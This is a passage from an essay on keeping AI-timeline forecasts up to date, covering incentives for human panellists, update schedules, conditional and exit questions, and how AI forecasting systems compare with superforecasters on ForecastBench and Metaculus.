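Paying participants has the most encouraging record of any remedy. LEAP, which pays its experts for each survey, kept at least about two-thirds of its first respondents for nine months, while the XPT seems to have lost half its experts in four months. But LEAP also requires much less work, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the money helped. An organiser could find out by randomly assigning participants different payments.

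Fixed update dates take fewer resources and address a different problem: people may publish only when the news suits them. The AI Futures Project's record shows the benefit, because it includes changes in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, and its April and November 2026 updates moved the date earlier. But a schedule alone is too slow when news comes quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five days after the April update, and the project published its November forecast between two scheduled ones because events were moving too fast to wait. Other forecasters could do the same by naming in advance the kinds of events that would trigger an extra update.

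A yearly survey is easier to maintain than a quarterly one. The AI Digest's survey is now annual, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to record new forecasts and compare them with events a year later. If the organisers link each person's answers across years, they will also have a matched panel.

After the April update, one reader suggested that forecasters keep their probabilities in a public file, with a date and a reason for every change, much as programmers track changes to software. A member of the AI Futures Project was interested in smaller, more frequent updates but wary of committing to something that might become a chore. That concern matters because lack of time is one reason forecasters stop updating. A public file prevents silent edits, but forecasters could still neglect to update it.

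The file is still worth having for whoever does the summarising. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows how a page about AI timelines could present such a record. The group, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, put forecasts from experts, Metaculus and three AI companies side by side. It dated each set, with dates ranging from 16 June to 11 August, and kept questions on the page after they had resolved or Metaculus had cancelled them.

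Anonymity should help people who fear headlines or their employers, but I have found no test of whether it makes them update more. It can weaken the bond between teammates, as one XPT participant found. Organisers can keep most of the benefit by giving each person a permanent alias, so readers can follow each person's changes without knowing who made them.

Unlike most forecasts, conditional forecasts remain useful after the forecaster stops updating them. In LEAP's Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress until 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose one panellist gave exactly those answers, thought the two scenarios equally likely, which implies an overall forecast of 6%, and then stopped responding. If rapid progress now looks 80% likely, you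 can estimate their current view as 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. This assumes that they would agree about the 80% and would react as they predicted, and the 2023 adversarial collaboration showed that people often don't. The result is still a better guess than 6%, and you can label it as a guess.

Exit questions may provide the most information for the effort. An organiser could ask people who leave whether they still hold their last forecast and, if not, whether their estimate is now higher or lower, and by roughly how much. The organiser could also ask whether their views on AI had anything to do with leaving. Nobody seems to have tried this on a panel of AI forecasters, so we don't know how many would reply. But in the model report above, replies from the eight silent doubters would have shown whether the full median was nearer 20% or 45%.

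### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts too, and they are attractive for this purpose because you can run one every day, ask it to explain each change, and not worry that it will get bored and stop. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides some evidence of whether to trust these forecasts. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI explains, systems can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and a program generates the others from data such as share prices.

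In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. The Institute considered parity more likely than superiority because the uncertainty ranges overlapped so much.

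This happened sooner than people expected. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. Parity suggests the experts' date was too late, although it isn't the same as winning.

The main objection is that the comparison relies, in effect, on an old human forecast. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human benchmark stays fixed, and the Institute agrees that its estimate grows less reliable with time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the criticism is sound.

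Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) collects other problems raised by superforecasters on LEAP. Many questions cover data-rich subjects such as weather and finance, where a machine's ability to look things up matters more than judgment. Companies can also enter many systems, and one may come out ahead by luck. If 20 systems were exactly as good as superforecasters, and each had a 5% chance of looking significantly better, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Early leads have also vanished. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind systems were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was by April.

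In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) made a more basic objection to the questions from prediction platforms. Entrants receive the current market price with each question, so a system could do well by repeating it. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none, human or machine, had beaten the price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This matters for AI timelines because forecasters have no well-informed market price for AGI in 2040 to repeat.

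Metaculus runs a separate comparison that avoids the frozen baseline, because its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every AI system individually in summer 2026. A team of all 274 AI systems did worse than the best ten, losing to the professionals by about 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters to a crowd doesn't always help.

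Together, these results make it hard to argue that AI systems are clearly worse than good human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) is one of the few forecasters to have said so publicly. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, and in August he linked to that post and explained why he had changed his mind. He also disclosed that he works with an AI forecasting company.

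AI progress seems to be harder to forecast than other topics, for AI systems as well as for people. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. One surprise at 5% proves little, but it fits a run of forecasts that were too slow. Alexander also describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Conditional questions would be the most useful for updating the views of people who have stopped publishing updates.

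An AI forecaster may also miss updates that people haven't published. Most of these systems search the web before they answer. If they find LEAP's median from May and a 2023 survey, but nothing from the people who have changed their minds privately, they may present the old numbers as current. I don't know of a test of this, but an organiser could run one by asking the same system for an AGI date with and without access to published forecasts.

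Switching to a newer model also creates a composition effect. Suppose a system forecasts a 30% chance of some milestone, its maker upgrades it, and the next day the forecast is 42%. The organiser should run both versions on the same day. If the old version still gives 30%, the whole 12-point rise comes from replacing the forecaster, and the chart should show a break. If the new version's forecast then rises to 45% over the following month, those 3 points are a response to news or to the passing of time.

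For now, a daily AI forecast may be most useful for deciding when to ask people again. It could track questions that resolve within months, such as METR's next time-horizon result or AI companies' revenue. When one of those forecasts changes sharply, the organiser would email the whole panel, including the people who stopped answering.
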